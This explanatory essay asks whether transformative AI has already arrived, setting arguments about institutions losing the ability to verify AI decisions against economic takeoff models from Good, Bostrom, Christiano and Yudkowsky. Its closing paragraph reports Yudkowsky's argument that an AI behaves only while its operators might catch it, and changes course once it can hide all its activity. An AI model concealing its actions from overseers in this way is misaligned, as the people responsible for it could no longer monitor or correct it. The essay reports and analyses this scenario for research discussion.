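# Has transformative AI already arrived? The claim compared with models of fast and slow takeoff

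## What would count as transformative AI having arrived?

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes human life as much as the agricultural revolution, when hunter-gatherers settled down to farm, or the industrial revolution, when machines and factories took over manufacturing. Most researchers who use the term mean a future event and disagree about when it will come. Some writers think it has already happened. This already-arrived view holds that transformative AI exists now, that it is already part of the systems society runs on, and that people will recognise its arrival only in hindsight. The rival view, continuing emergence, holds that AI is spreading and improving but has not yet caused a change that large. Models of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, treat the decisive change as still ahead or only just beginning.

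Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Someone who says transformative AI has arrived may mean that a capable enough system exists, that businesses are using one, or that society has begun to change because of it. With earlier technologies, these events happened decades apart.

### An actual transition or a possible one

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Most later writers start from this definition. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted a label for the kinds of AI that could matter most to the world, without first having to settle whether a machine can have feelings.

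That leaves a lot to judgement, as Karnofsky admits, so he added a longer definition. AI qualifies under it by fitting any of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
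- It is itself the main driver of a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. The jobs test concerns ability, so a system in a laboratory could pass it while every office in the world went on as before. That system would not meet the rough definition, which requires the transition to have happened. So even under the founding document's own definitions, transformative AI could have arrived by one and not by the other.

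Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, needed a definition she could use in a forecasting model, and hers depends more on what AI is able to do. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about her 2020 draft report, she described software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives the same threshold as growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year in gross world product, the world's total economic output. The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution. Cotra said in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that growth was roughly 0.1 percent a year before it and roughly 1 percent after, compared with 2 to 3 percent now.

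Cotra means systems that would speed up growth this much *if* their makers sold them in a free market and people used them wherever it was profitable. If the makers did something else with them, such as seek a military advantage, the growth might never happen. Transformative AI in her sense could therefore exist while the world economy still grew at 3 percent a year. This would be impossible under Karnofsky's rough definition, unless the transition took some form that didn't show up in output figures.

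This leaves some room for the view that transformative AI has already arrived, though less than it might seem. Ordinary growth is no evidence that an unreleased system isn't transformative, but it is decent evidence against one that has long been on open sale, because by then people should be using it wherever it is profitable. It is hard to say how long is long enough, but the history of the factory motor (below) suggests allowing some time.

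Cotra has also lowered her threshold. By 2022 she thought that a system good mainly at software engineering might be enough, because it could speed up AI research and bring later advances sooner. If an economy-transforming system were ten years of human research away, a tool that made the research ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. By this standard, a system can count as transformative because of what it leads to, so the date of arrival could be earlier, when the tool's direct effects outside programming may still be small.

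The comparison with the industrial revolution also depends on what is measured. Cotra counts the change in the rate of growth, and nothing since the industrial revolution has multiplied that rate by ten. Added output would give a different answer. An economy growing at 1 percent a year slightly more than doubles in eighty years, while one growing at 2 to 3 percent grows to between five and eleven times its size. By that measure, the computer age has already outdone the industrial revolution, and anyone who credits software with a large share of recent growth could say that transformative software arrived decades ago.

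Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, it published a note charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. But Open Philanthropy conceded in a footnote that it did not expect to see the full effects of AI within its forecast period, only a decent chance that developments in AI would lock them in. It suggested that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may similarly have been almost guaranteed by 1810, although most of them had yet to happen.

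That footnote is about as favorable to the already-arrived view as the early literature gets. If lock-in is the criterion, a transition can be settled before anyone can measure it. Nobody in 1810 had a way to check for lock-in, though, and we can't check for it today either.

### How large a change?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that people were using "transformative" for AI-driven changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. All three require what they call practical irreversibility, which means that no group could undo the change, even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this requirement because healthcare and trade depend on it, so an attempt to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons also meet it, though few people rely on them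 in daily life, because they permanently changed the calculations behind wars between great powers.

Beyond that, the levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how large it is for its time).

*Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical model is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.

*Transformative AI*, their middle level, could change most important aspects of life and society. Their examples of change on this scale are electricity and the internal combustion engine, which economists class as general-purpose technologies. Such technologies start with much room for improvement and become widely used, with many applications and spillovers into other fields. A key sign of this level is a rise in productivity across the economy.

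*Radically transformative AI* would have effects as broad as those of transformative AI, and extreme enough to change the course of long-run measures of human progress or reverse trends that had looked permanent. The only precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

What Karnofsky calls transformative AI is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, not the middle level to which they give that name. From here on, the term has Karnofsky's meaning. The gap between the two levels matters a great deal for claims of arrival. Comparing AI with electricity is the usual way of saying that AI is a very big deal, but it puts AI on the middle level, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard electricity as indispensable but short of an industrial revolution. A writer who proves that society can no longer do without AI has therefore proved irreversibility, but must still show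 breadth and extremity.

Like Cotra, they define their levels by potential. They thought that surveillance and autonomous weapons might reach the narrow level through wider use of the AI of the time, without further technical advances. If that is enough to count, transformative AI arrived some time ago. They also point out that no single technology has clearly caused a change at the radical level. Researchers disagree about whether steam power did, and clusters of technologies working together with social conditions seem a better explanation. AI may be such a cluster, since it includes language, vision and robotics. In that case, its arrival may be as hard to date to a single year as the start of the industrial revolution.

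Usage has not settled since. Maas surveyed how researchers use the term, and *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* summarizes the recurring themes as irreversible change across all of society and comparison with the two great revolutions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* notes the lack of clarity and chooses a broader sense, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". This definition is much easier to meet, because a large enough shift in military power would qualify even if most people's lives stayed the same.

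### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

People often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" as if they meant the same thing as "transformative AI". *Transformative AI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, usefully distinguishes the first two terms, which refer to what a system can do, from "transformative AI", which refers to its effects on the world.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in how many tasks the AI must match people on and which people it is compared with. RAND Europe (2025) uses the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, while some forecasters require AGI to match the best human experts in virtually every field. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Karnofsky quotes, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human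 performance in virtually all domains of interest.

The singularity is a hypothetical moment when technological progress, usually through AI that improves AI, becomes so fast that people cannot foresee what comes after it. The term also has a mathematical meaning. Cotra explains that if the economy's growth rate keeps rising, a curve fitted to past output will reach infinity in finite time. She takes this as a reason to build limits into the model rather than to expect infinite output.

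Transformative AI requires none of these. A system could be superb at a few important sciences, poor at nearly everything else, and still set off the transition. Karnofsky thought AGI would probably qualify under his longer definition. But if someone demonstrated AGI tomorrow, that would show what a machine can do, and its effects would remain to be seen.

### Three dates for one technology

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April report from the research organisation RAND, break the question of arrival into three dates. (Language models drafted most of the text, as the report discloses, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.)

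*Capability existence* comes when any system first has the ability in question, most likely inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include that ability, but before broad effects appear. The *onset of societal transformation* comes when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states at significant scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability while economists tend to forecast transformation, so one who predicts AGI by 2030 and another who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

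Forecasts depend heavily on which milestone people are asked to predict. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Those dates are now too old to rely on, but they were 69 years apart for two closely related ideas. The RAND researchers add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

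Their last date also has a much lower threshold than Karnofsky's definition. A clear and sizeable effect on the job market would be enough for an onset, but that is far less than an industrial revolution. AI could therefore meet the criteria for all three dates without settling whether transformative AI has arrived.

A capability can exist years before it is widely used, as the electric motor in American factories shows. Devine (1983) puts the first use of one in a factory 45 years before 1929, so the capability existed by 1884. In 1889, motors supplied 15,000 horsepower to American manufacturing, while steam engines and other prime movers supplied nearly six million, according to historical statistics that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*.

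| Year | All factory power (thousand horsepower) | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 10,988 | 494 | 4.5% |
| 1904 | 13,033 | 1,517 | 11.6% |
| 1909 | 18,062 | 4,582 | 25.4% |
| 1914 | 21,565 | 8,392 | 38.9% |
| 1919 | 28,397 | 15,612 | 55.0% |
| 1929 | 41,122 | 33,844 | 82.3% |

The date when factories deployed the electric motor shifts by most of a decade depending on the threshold chosen. It could be 1909, when motors supplied a quarter of factory power, or some year between 1914 and 1919, when they passed half. Devine's estimates roughly agree, with electricity replacing steam as the main source of motive power by 1920 and motors accounting for about 78 percent of capacity in 1929.

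The wider effects came later still. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War, and they trace this to a new kind of factory organised around the electric generator. On this evidence, transformation began around the 1920s, some four decades after the first motor.

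Part of the reason for the delay is mechanical. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three steps. Factory owners first used large electric motors to turn the same long line shafts that steam engines had turned, with belts carrying the power to each machine. These factories had electricity but worked much as they had before. Owners then divided the machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor, which did away with the shafts.

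An observer in 1900 would have had trouble judging whether the electrical age had arrived. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites the economist Paul David's 1990 estimates that, at the turn of the century, 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors did less than 5 percent of the mechanical work in factories. Someone who declared that year that the electrical age had arrived would have been right about what the technology could do and where it was heading. People remember that afterwards, but the same person would have been wrong about deployment and about twenty years early on productivity.

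AI may not follow this timetable. People can get software over the internet without tearing out machinery, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might help with its own deployment, and they warn against assuming that past delays will recur. Still, the number of users measures deployment at best, and does not show whether people have reorganized their work around the tool or added it to their existing routines.

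Under Karnofsky's definition, the electric motor might never count as having arrived. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that electricity did not on its own change the long-run measures of human progress the way the industrial revolution did, so it would not meet the definition even though it spread into nearly everything and nobody could now remove it.

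## How does the argument that AI is already embedded in infrastructure run?

Amarda Shehu has made the fullest case that AI's decisive change is happening without a visible moment of arrival. She is an AI researcher and the chief AI officer of George Mason University, where her job is to put AI to use across the institution. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, an essay for general readers, she writes, "We will not recognize AGI as it arrives." She expects no agreed moment of arrival, and thinks people will look back and see that they had already handed much of their decision-making to systems whose reasoning they could no longer trace, check or override.

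The essay accompanies a 2025 journal article in which Shehu describes AGI as arriving through a gradual loss of people's power to verify decisions. This is an unusual use of the term, since she means something that happens to institutions and not an ability of a machine. She doesn't use the term "transformative AI" either, so getting from her work to the already-arrived view takes some reconstruction:

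1. Organisations have made AI part of the systems they use for daily work and decisions.
2. People first use the AI as an aid and then let it decide, in steps too small for anyone to notice.
3. Institutions take up new AI faster than they learn to oversee it.
4. People therefore lose the ability to check how important decisions came about.
5. This loss, across a whole society, is a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
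6. Since no single step crosses a line, people will recognise the change only afterwards.

*Conclusion:* transformative AI has arrived, whether or not anyone has noticed.

Shehu makes every part of this argument except the comparison with the two great revolutions. Three other versions of the argument include attempts at that comparison. Usage data can show how far organisations depend on AI, but the remaining steps could still fail even if organisations depend on it a great deal.

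### From aid to agent

At George Mason, the handover of authority to AI began with tools that nobody found alarming. AI helped students digest their readings, helped faculty write syllabi that complied with regulations, and drafted memos for staff. Then scheduling assistants that used to propose meeting times started confirming them, and other systems began to prioritise tasks or recommend which resources students should concentrate on. At some institutions AI now influences admissions, which worries Shehu. People accept hundreds of recommendations, one after another, without anyone deciding to give up authority.

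Her shortest example is email. Spam filters came first, then priority inboxes, then suggested replies, and now software can handle whole threads, including negotiating meeting times, with very little human involvement. She argues that there was no moment when email stopped being a tool and became an agent. It helps to list who decides what at each stage.

| Stage | What the software settles alone | What the person still does |
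|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Which messages to hide as junk | Looks in the junk folder now and then |
| Priority inbox | Which messages to show first | Reads and answers |
| Suggested replies | Nothing, since it only offers wording | Chooses, edits and sends |
| Email agent | What to answer, when to meet, when to follow up | Gives instructions and corrects mistakes |

Each system in the sequence can make a wider range of decisions than the one before it, but autonomy does not rise steadily. The spam filter is the crudest of the four, yet it acts alone on every message and few people review its work, so it can cause someone to miss an invitation. Suggested replies take much more ability but do nothing until someone taps one. Only the agent combines a wide range of decisions with permission to act, so it can accept an invitation on someone's behalf.

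A series of small steps describes well how people hand decisions over to software, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how much they have handed over, because ten thousand decisions about junk mail probably matter less than one decision to reject an applicant. A better measure would take into account what the software may do without approval, how much harm its mistakes cause and how easily someone can undo them.

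If there was no particular moment when email became an agent, that explains how people could miss the change, but it isn't evidence of how far the change has gone. Similarly, no particular grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, but that doesn't mean a few grains are already a heap.

Another question is who receives the authority that people give up. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, discuss one case in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). China's central officials have long judged their subordinates by official statistics, which the subordinates have long manipulated. If central officials switch to reports written by language models, local officials will have a strong incentive to produce documents that make those reports flattering. Either side might gain power, depending on the details. In either case, AI would have become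 part of how the state makes decisions, and power would have moved from some people to others.

### Adoption ahead of oversight

Shehu defines an institution's *absorption capacity* as the speed at which it can take in new AI and adjust its rules while keeping meaningful oversight. The *absorption gap* is the distance between the AI it uses and its ability to govern that AI. She sees this gap at her university. Models change within weeks and suppliers add features overnight, but the university sets budgets once a year, takes years to revise a curriculum and sends every policy through committees. By the time staff have finished guidelines for one model, the supplier may have replaced it, so she describes the work as documenting AI rather than governing it.

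A university that is slow to write AI policy can still get AI features quickly, because they appear in office software it already has. Slow approval is more of a barrier to large, deliberate installations such as an admissions system, where a committee that needs a year to write a policy may also need a year to approve a purchase.

Some of her evidence for the gap also counts against the argument that AI is already embedded. Her daughter's public school system signed contracts with Google for AI tools without giving teachers meaningful training. Some teachers then refused to let students use even simple machine learning in science projects and threatened to discipline them for cheating. Oversight failed, but the teachers were also keeping AI out of students' work, so a survey that counted signed contracts would record adoption where very little had changed in practice.

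According to the abstract of Shehu's article, her observations come from one large public university and her own experience. They show that the pattern occurs but give little idea of how common it is. A gap also doesn't have to keep widening, because an organisation can stay on one version of a model, limit what the software may do, or wait. Shehu doubts that regulation which adapts along with the technology can work fast enough, though she admits that she has no good answers.

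### Losing the ability to check

Shehu worries most about *epistemic drift*, her term for the gradual loss of people's ability to verify what their systems do. Her laboratory uses AI to find patterns in biological data that no person could spot. When the system is wrong, the researchers struggle to understand the error well enough to prevent it in another context. It also bothers her that they struggle to understand why the system is right. The problem gets worse when one system's output becomes the input of a second and then a third.

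She thinks the problem is even worse in administration. When a student appeals a decision that an algorithm helped to make, the university can tell the student how accurate the algorithm is on average, but that doesn't explain why the student got that decision.

In these cases, checking an answer can mean retracing how the system reached it or finding out whether it is right. A biologist can test a predicted pattern in the lab without knowing how the model found it, and an office worker can compare a summary with the original memo. But nobody will ever see how a rejected applicant would have done, so people can examine only the reasons for the decision. Drift is therefore a far bigger problem in decisions about people than in much of science and office work, even when the models are equally opaque.

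Shehu regards oversight based only on outcomes as fragile, and Farrell and Shalizi give a technical reason that supports this view. Training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and the model may give no sign that a situation is rare. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that the model is right in an unusual case, and the cases people appeal are probably unusual.

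People had trouble checking and contesting consequential decisions long before AI. Farrell and Shalizi retell a story from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers across the country could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch for it to qualify for a better price. Farmers felt that they were being robbed but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked so technical. Opacity alone therefore can't mark the arrival of a new era, and the argument holds only if AI makes it much worse.

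A patient investigator could have worked out what the elevator owners were doing, while some of what a language model keeps or discards may correspond to no human concept. But that would be a difference in degree, and nobody has shown how large it is. Shehu thinks that people are quickly losing their ability to understand these systems, but that it is "not lost yet". Taken at her word, she is describing a transition in progress, which puts her closer to continuing emergence than her remark about hindsight suggests.

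### From widely used to transformative

Even if organisations everywhere have handed decisions to software they cannot check, transformative AI may not have arrived. Shehu suggests that AI has become infrastructure if people react to a model's failure as they would to a failure of infrastructure. For example, when a major model update breaks their writing or customer-support routines, users complain that part of their working day has stopped functioning. This is a reasonable sign of dependence, but email met the same test decades ago, and nobody considers it as transformative as the invention of farming.

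A single system in a laboratory could count as transformative under Karnofsky's longer definition, so wide use isn't necessary. According to *Transformative AI*, the effects that count can come through the economy, state power or international security. Wide use can lead to these effects, but an observer still has to check whether they have occurred.

*Is ChatGPT TAI?*, a question posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, skips that step. The questioner was inclined to say yes, because ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days and prompted Google to declare a "code red". Somebody replied that the system was impressive but had not solved the key remaining challenges. A free website can also gain a million users in a week just by being interesting.

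A loss of verification could in principle be large enough to justify the comparison with the industrial revolution. If courts, hospitals and ministries all ran on decisions that nobody could explain, people would be living under a different kind of government. Shehu also describes how many small systems might have a large combined effect. For example, a hospital's AI minimises costs, an insurer's minimises payouts and a patient group's maximises access to treatment. Each does what its owner wants, but together they may produce results that nobody wants or can easily steer. She sees early signs in recommendation algorithms that polarise their users and pricing algorithms that push up prices. She doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, although the comparison depends on it.

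### The claim that existing AI is enough

A bolder argument supplies the missing scale by claiming that existing AI would transform the world if it merely spread. People were already making this sufficiency argument in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It starts from a hypothetical in which computer chips stop improving and nobody invents anything beyond the AI of the day, which included the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) and an older technique for generating images.

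If that AI spread to every product and task, according to the argument, robots would do most of the work, including most physical work, and the remaining necessary jobs would be in researching and applying AI and robotics. People would live on a universal basic income and would teach or perform because they liked it. Software would tailor entertainment to each viewer, and human-scripted films would survive the way stage plays do now. Humanity would also settle other planets, although even supporters weren't sure that this required AI. On this view, AI's limited reach so far doesn't undermine the argument, because the industrial revolution hasn't reached everywhere either, and most countries are still poorer than the United States was when the personal computer appeared in the 1970s.

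Critics replied that the scenario depends on a lot of unacknowledged invention. An engineer who wants a drone to stop hitting branches might fail at first, then spend two years on the problem, have several clever ideas and patent one of them. If this work counts as innovation, the frozen world never gets the drone or most of its other robots. If it doesn't count, "existing AI" means everything that anyone could ever build with existing methods.

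The second reading makes the claim far more plausible but also weaker. Farrell and Shalizi note that the transformer still underlies language models in 2026. ChatGPT and everything descended from it would therefore count as AI that the world already had in 2021, leaving aside the improvement in chips. The claim becomes mostly a forecast about engineering, and hardly anyone who believes that transformative AI lies ahead would need to disagree with it.

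Robots were the weakest part of the case. The commercial examples in 2021 were things like robot vacuum cleaners and machines that carry shelves around warehouses, and both could run on older software without the new AI. Sceptics compared the situation to the New York subway. An inventor ran a short demonstration line under Broadway in about 1870, but the city did not have roughly its full network until about 1940. Supporters blamed the slow progress on a shortage of engineers who understood both robotics and modern AI, and on the low wages that a robot has to undercut. Those obstacles may have been real, but that doesn't show that the robots would have come without them.

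Existing methods would be sufficient only if routine engineering alone could turn them into cheap, reliable robots and governments chose something like a basic income. Even then, the argument would show only that AI has the potential to be transformative, which might satisfy Cotra's definition but not Karnofsky's rough one. The argument would have a better chance if AI were frozen at today's level rather than at 2021's.

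### A process that began with ChatGPT

By 2023 a more cautious version of the argument had appeared, which allows for further improvement in AI. It treats transformative AI as a process that began with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Once companies have written software around one model, they can swap in a better one with little effort, so each improvement reaches users sooner than the last. People working alongside AI also produce data that helps the next system take over more of the job. This does not require a remarkable invention, as long as the models' capabilities stay ahead of the uses people can find for them.

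The mechanism is believable, but the growth that supporters project from it is far below the tenfold acceleration that Cotra took from the industrial revolution. They suggest that productivity growth might rise from 2 percent a year to 4 percent for five or ten years. After ten years, output would be about 21 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The comparison would start to look fair if the higher rate lasted for eighty years, when output would be nearly five times what it would otherwise have been. So the process version needs a boost that persists for generations or keeps growing, and nobody can tell from the first few years whether a boost will do either.

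Supporters also point to the early steam engine of 1698 and the flying shuttle of 1733, a device that sped up weaving. Both now look like the start of an enormous change, although they had little visible effect on the labour market until the nineteenth century. But these dates are famous because of what followed. If steam engines had only ever pumped water out of mines, 1698 would matter mainly to historians of mining. The comparison treats GPT-3.5 as a similar turning point before its long-term effects are known.

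The choice of GPT-3.5 as the starting point is also a little arbitrary. Someone interested in causes might start with the transformer, which dates from 2017, when it was what Farrell and Shalizi call a technical improvement in machine translation. The public noticed when ChatGPT came out, but that is an odd criterion for a transition that people are supposed to recognise only in hindsight.

### The great break as something already past

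"The Singularity has happened," Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), long before ChatGPT, and "we call it 'the industrial revolution'". In his view it was over by the end of 1918. He argues that it had every feature science fiction expects of a singularity: unpredictable exponential growth in technology, a disorienting change in human life, the conquest of distance, the fusion of people with machines, and vast inhuman intelligences. For him, these intelligences are markets and modern bureaucracies, which process information on an enormous scale, tend constantly to expand, and treat the people inside them as disposable.

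Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), accepts the idea without the end date. He thinks people are living in the middle of a "Slow Singularity", in which mechanisation, electrification, computers and AI are successive rounds of one long transformation. The 2026 joint essay calls AI another stage in the "Long Industrial Revolution".

Farrell and Shalizi class language models with markets and bureaucracies as *social technologies*, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. All of these work by discarding detail. A price reduces everything about how a product came to exist to one number, a census puts people into categories, and a language model compresses a vast amount of text into statistical patterns. These simplifications are useful, but the lost detail can matter. For instance, the branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabularies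 that the Pentagon runs a programme to agree on terms. A language model could translate between them very well, but some of the wording reflects real differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation may hide those differences until something goes wrong.

Parts of this sound like the already-arrived view. The two write that very large transformations "may already be underway" and may be hard to describe in current political language. But on their account, the change that has certainly happened is the rise of industrial society, which AI did not cause. Under Karnofsky's definition, transformative AI must bring about a transition, so AI that is a late stage of a transition with another cause doesn't qualify.

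AI would count as transformative if it reorganised society about as thoroughly as markets or bureaucracy did. Farrell and Shalizi say only that it is "perhaps even comparable" to these. They would rather people studied what AI is doing to institutions now than argued about whether it will transform the human condition.

The long view also creates a problem for Shehu. She describes people living under impersonal systems that nobody fully understands or can easily steer, but Shalizi thinks this had already happened by 1918. If he is right, some of what she observes at her university may be normal for large modern organisations, even if the software is new.

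### Could the claim turn out to be false?

Shalizi explains the late recognition of the industrial singularity with Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. He was writing about events almost a century old, and a reader can dispute his checklist item by item. Applying the idea to the present is riskier. If a theory predicts that nobody will notice the transition, the lack of visible signs can't count against it, and a world without a transition would look the same.

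Enthusiasts once expected people to print their own clothes, toys and furniture at home. One of them could have claimed that the 3D-printing revolution had already happened and that everybody would recognize it later. History is full of transitions that people missed at the time, but only because the supposed transitions that never happened have been forgotten.

Saying that transformative AI arrived with GPT-3.5, in the sense that it has begun, is partly a forecast, because it depends on what happens next. Similarly, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had started, because that depended on the next thirty years. Such a forecast can be checked only if it includes a date, so it isn't enough to say that future generations will understand. Supporters of the process version did give a date in 2023, when they expected AI to have greatly increased the world's output of cognitive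 work by 2025.

Shehu's claim is easier to test than her talk of hindsight suggests, because we can check today whether people are able to reconstruct a decision. Auditors could sample rejected applications, refused loans and denied benefits, ask each institution to explain them, and see whether it could reverse any that were mistaken. They could include decisions made without AI for comparison, since human committees are often bad at explaining themselves, and repeat the exercise every few years. If institutions could explain and reverse AI-assisted decisions as well as the others, she would be wrong about drift. If they did much worse with AI-assisted decisions and kept getting worse, she would be right about drift, but someone would still have to show that the change was on the scale of the industrial revolution.

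## What do models of fast and slow takeoff predict?

Takeoff models estimate how fast a takeoff would be and what the world would look like during it. Nearly all of them assume a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. They differ on how strong the feedback is, what limits it, and how much the world will have changed because of weaker AI before the feedback takes hold. Most of the models give numerical estimates, which people can compare with events. It is harder to check a claim whose truth is supposed to become clear later.

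### Good's feedback argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

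Good's argument doesn't imply a particular speed of takeoff. Each generation of machines is a better designer than the last, but it may face a harder design problem, because its predecessors have already found the easy improvements. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combines both effects in one equation, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of further progress ("recalcitrance").

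Suppose the machine supplies all the effort to improve itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty of improving it stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty falls as the machine improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If the difficulty rises any faster, progress slows even though the machine is still improving itself, so recursive self-improvement is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

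The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this step in Good's argument because ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and because enormous growth in computing power has often brought only modest gains in what computers can do. An explosion could still happen if machines added research effort faster than the ideas ran out, but anyone who predicts one has to show that they would. Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion, reviewed the evidence at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and still listed the rate of return as an open problem.

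On Bostrom's scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers use these terms differently, and most of what they call "slow takeoff" would be moderate on his scale.

### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested using economic output to tell fast takeoff from slow. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He expected the same pattern on longer timescales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

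| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by current standards. It requires economic growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, about six times the current rate of roughly 3 percent.

He expected this for two reasons. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so developers will probably build somewhat worse AI before they build extremely powerful AI. He also thought the somewhat worse AI would have almost as big an impact. If AI that could make the economy grow by 100 percent a year is coming, AI that could make it grow by 50 percent a year should arrive earlier, probably by years rather than months.

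This is why slow takeoff implies a larger impact earlier. If two worlds reach superintelligence on the same day, people in the slow-takeoff world will have been using very powerful AI for years by then, while life in the fast-takeoff world will still look much as it did before. A graph of both paths on the blog Astral Codex Ten shows the slow one higher at every point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leading proponent of fast takeoff, thought this framing was misleading. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to come later too, so their forecasts put the big effects further away from 2021, when he was writing. Christiano's comparison is also correct, because it measures back from the arrival of superintelligence.

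The historical record mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since, not even during the industrial revolution. Estimates of output that long ago are very rough, so even the two early cases may not be real. But none of these transitions involved a technology that could do its own research, which is the reason to expect something different this time.

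*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because it starts out as a tiny part of the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. Total output then grows by 6 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the second, 42 percent in the third and 113 percent in the fourth. Output would have risen by only about 79 percent over the four years before that last jump, so the test would count the takeoff as fast, even though AI grew at a steady rate. If AI tripled every year instead, the same economy would have a slow takeoff.

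A "fast" result can therefore include two or three years of growth that would be obvious to any economist. Because the test requires one doubling to finish before another begins, observers can apply it with confidence only afterwards, so it is useful for settling bets but not much use as a warning.

### Yudkowsky's threshold objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's case line by line and then debated it with him. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker system nearly always comes before a stronger one, but not that the weaker system has nearly as much effect.

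His best example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. He says the pile was almost able to do this an hour earlier. Physicists had also experimented with nuclear systems before then, but hadn't got much useful power out of them. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but these weren't just slightly slower versions of it. In both cases, the technology improved smoothly, but its usefulness increased suddenly.

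Christiano had already granted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule. He thought people who expected a jump in AI needed arguments as strong as the physics of a chain reaction, and he hadn't found any.

Yudkowsky offered two reasons for a jump that don't depend on how AI works internally. The first is that other people get in the way. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Obstacles like this might hold back weaker AI until one was able to get around them. The second reason is strategic. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, because they might catch it. It would lose that reason once it could hide everything, so a small gain in ability could produce a very large change in behaviour.

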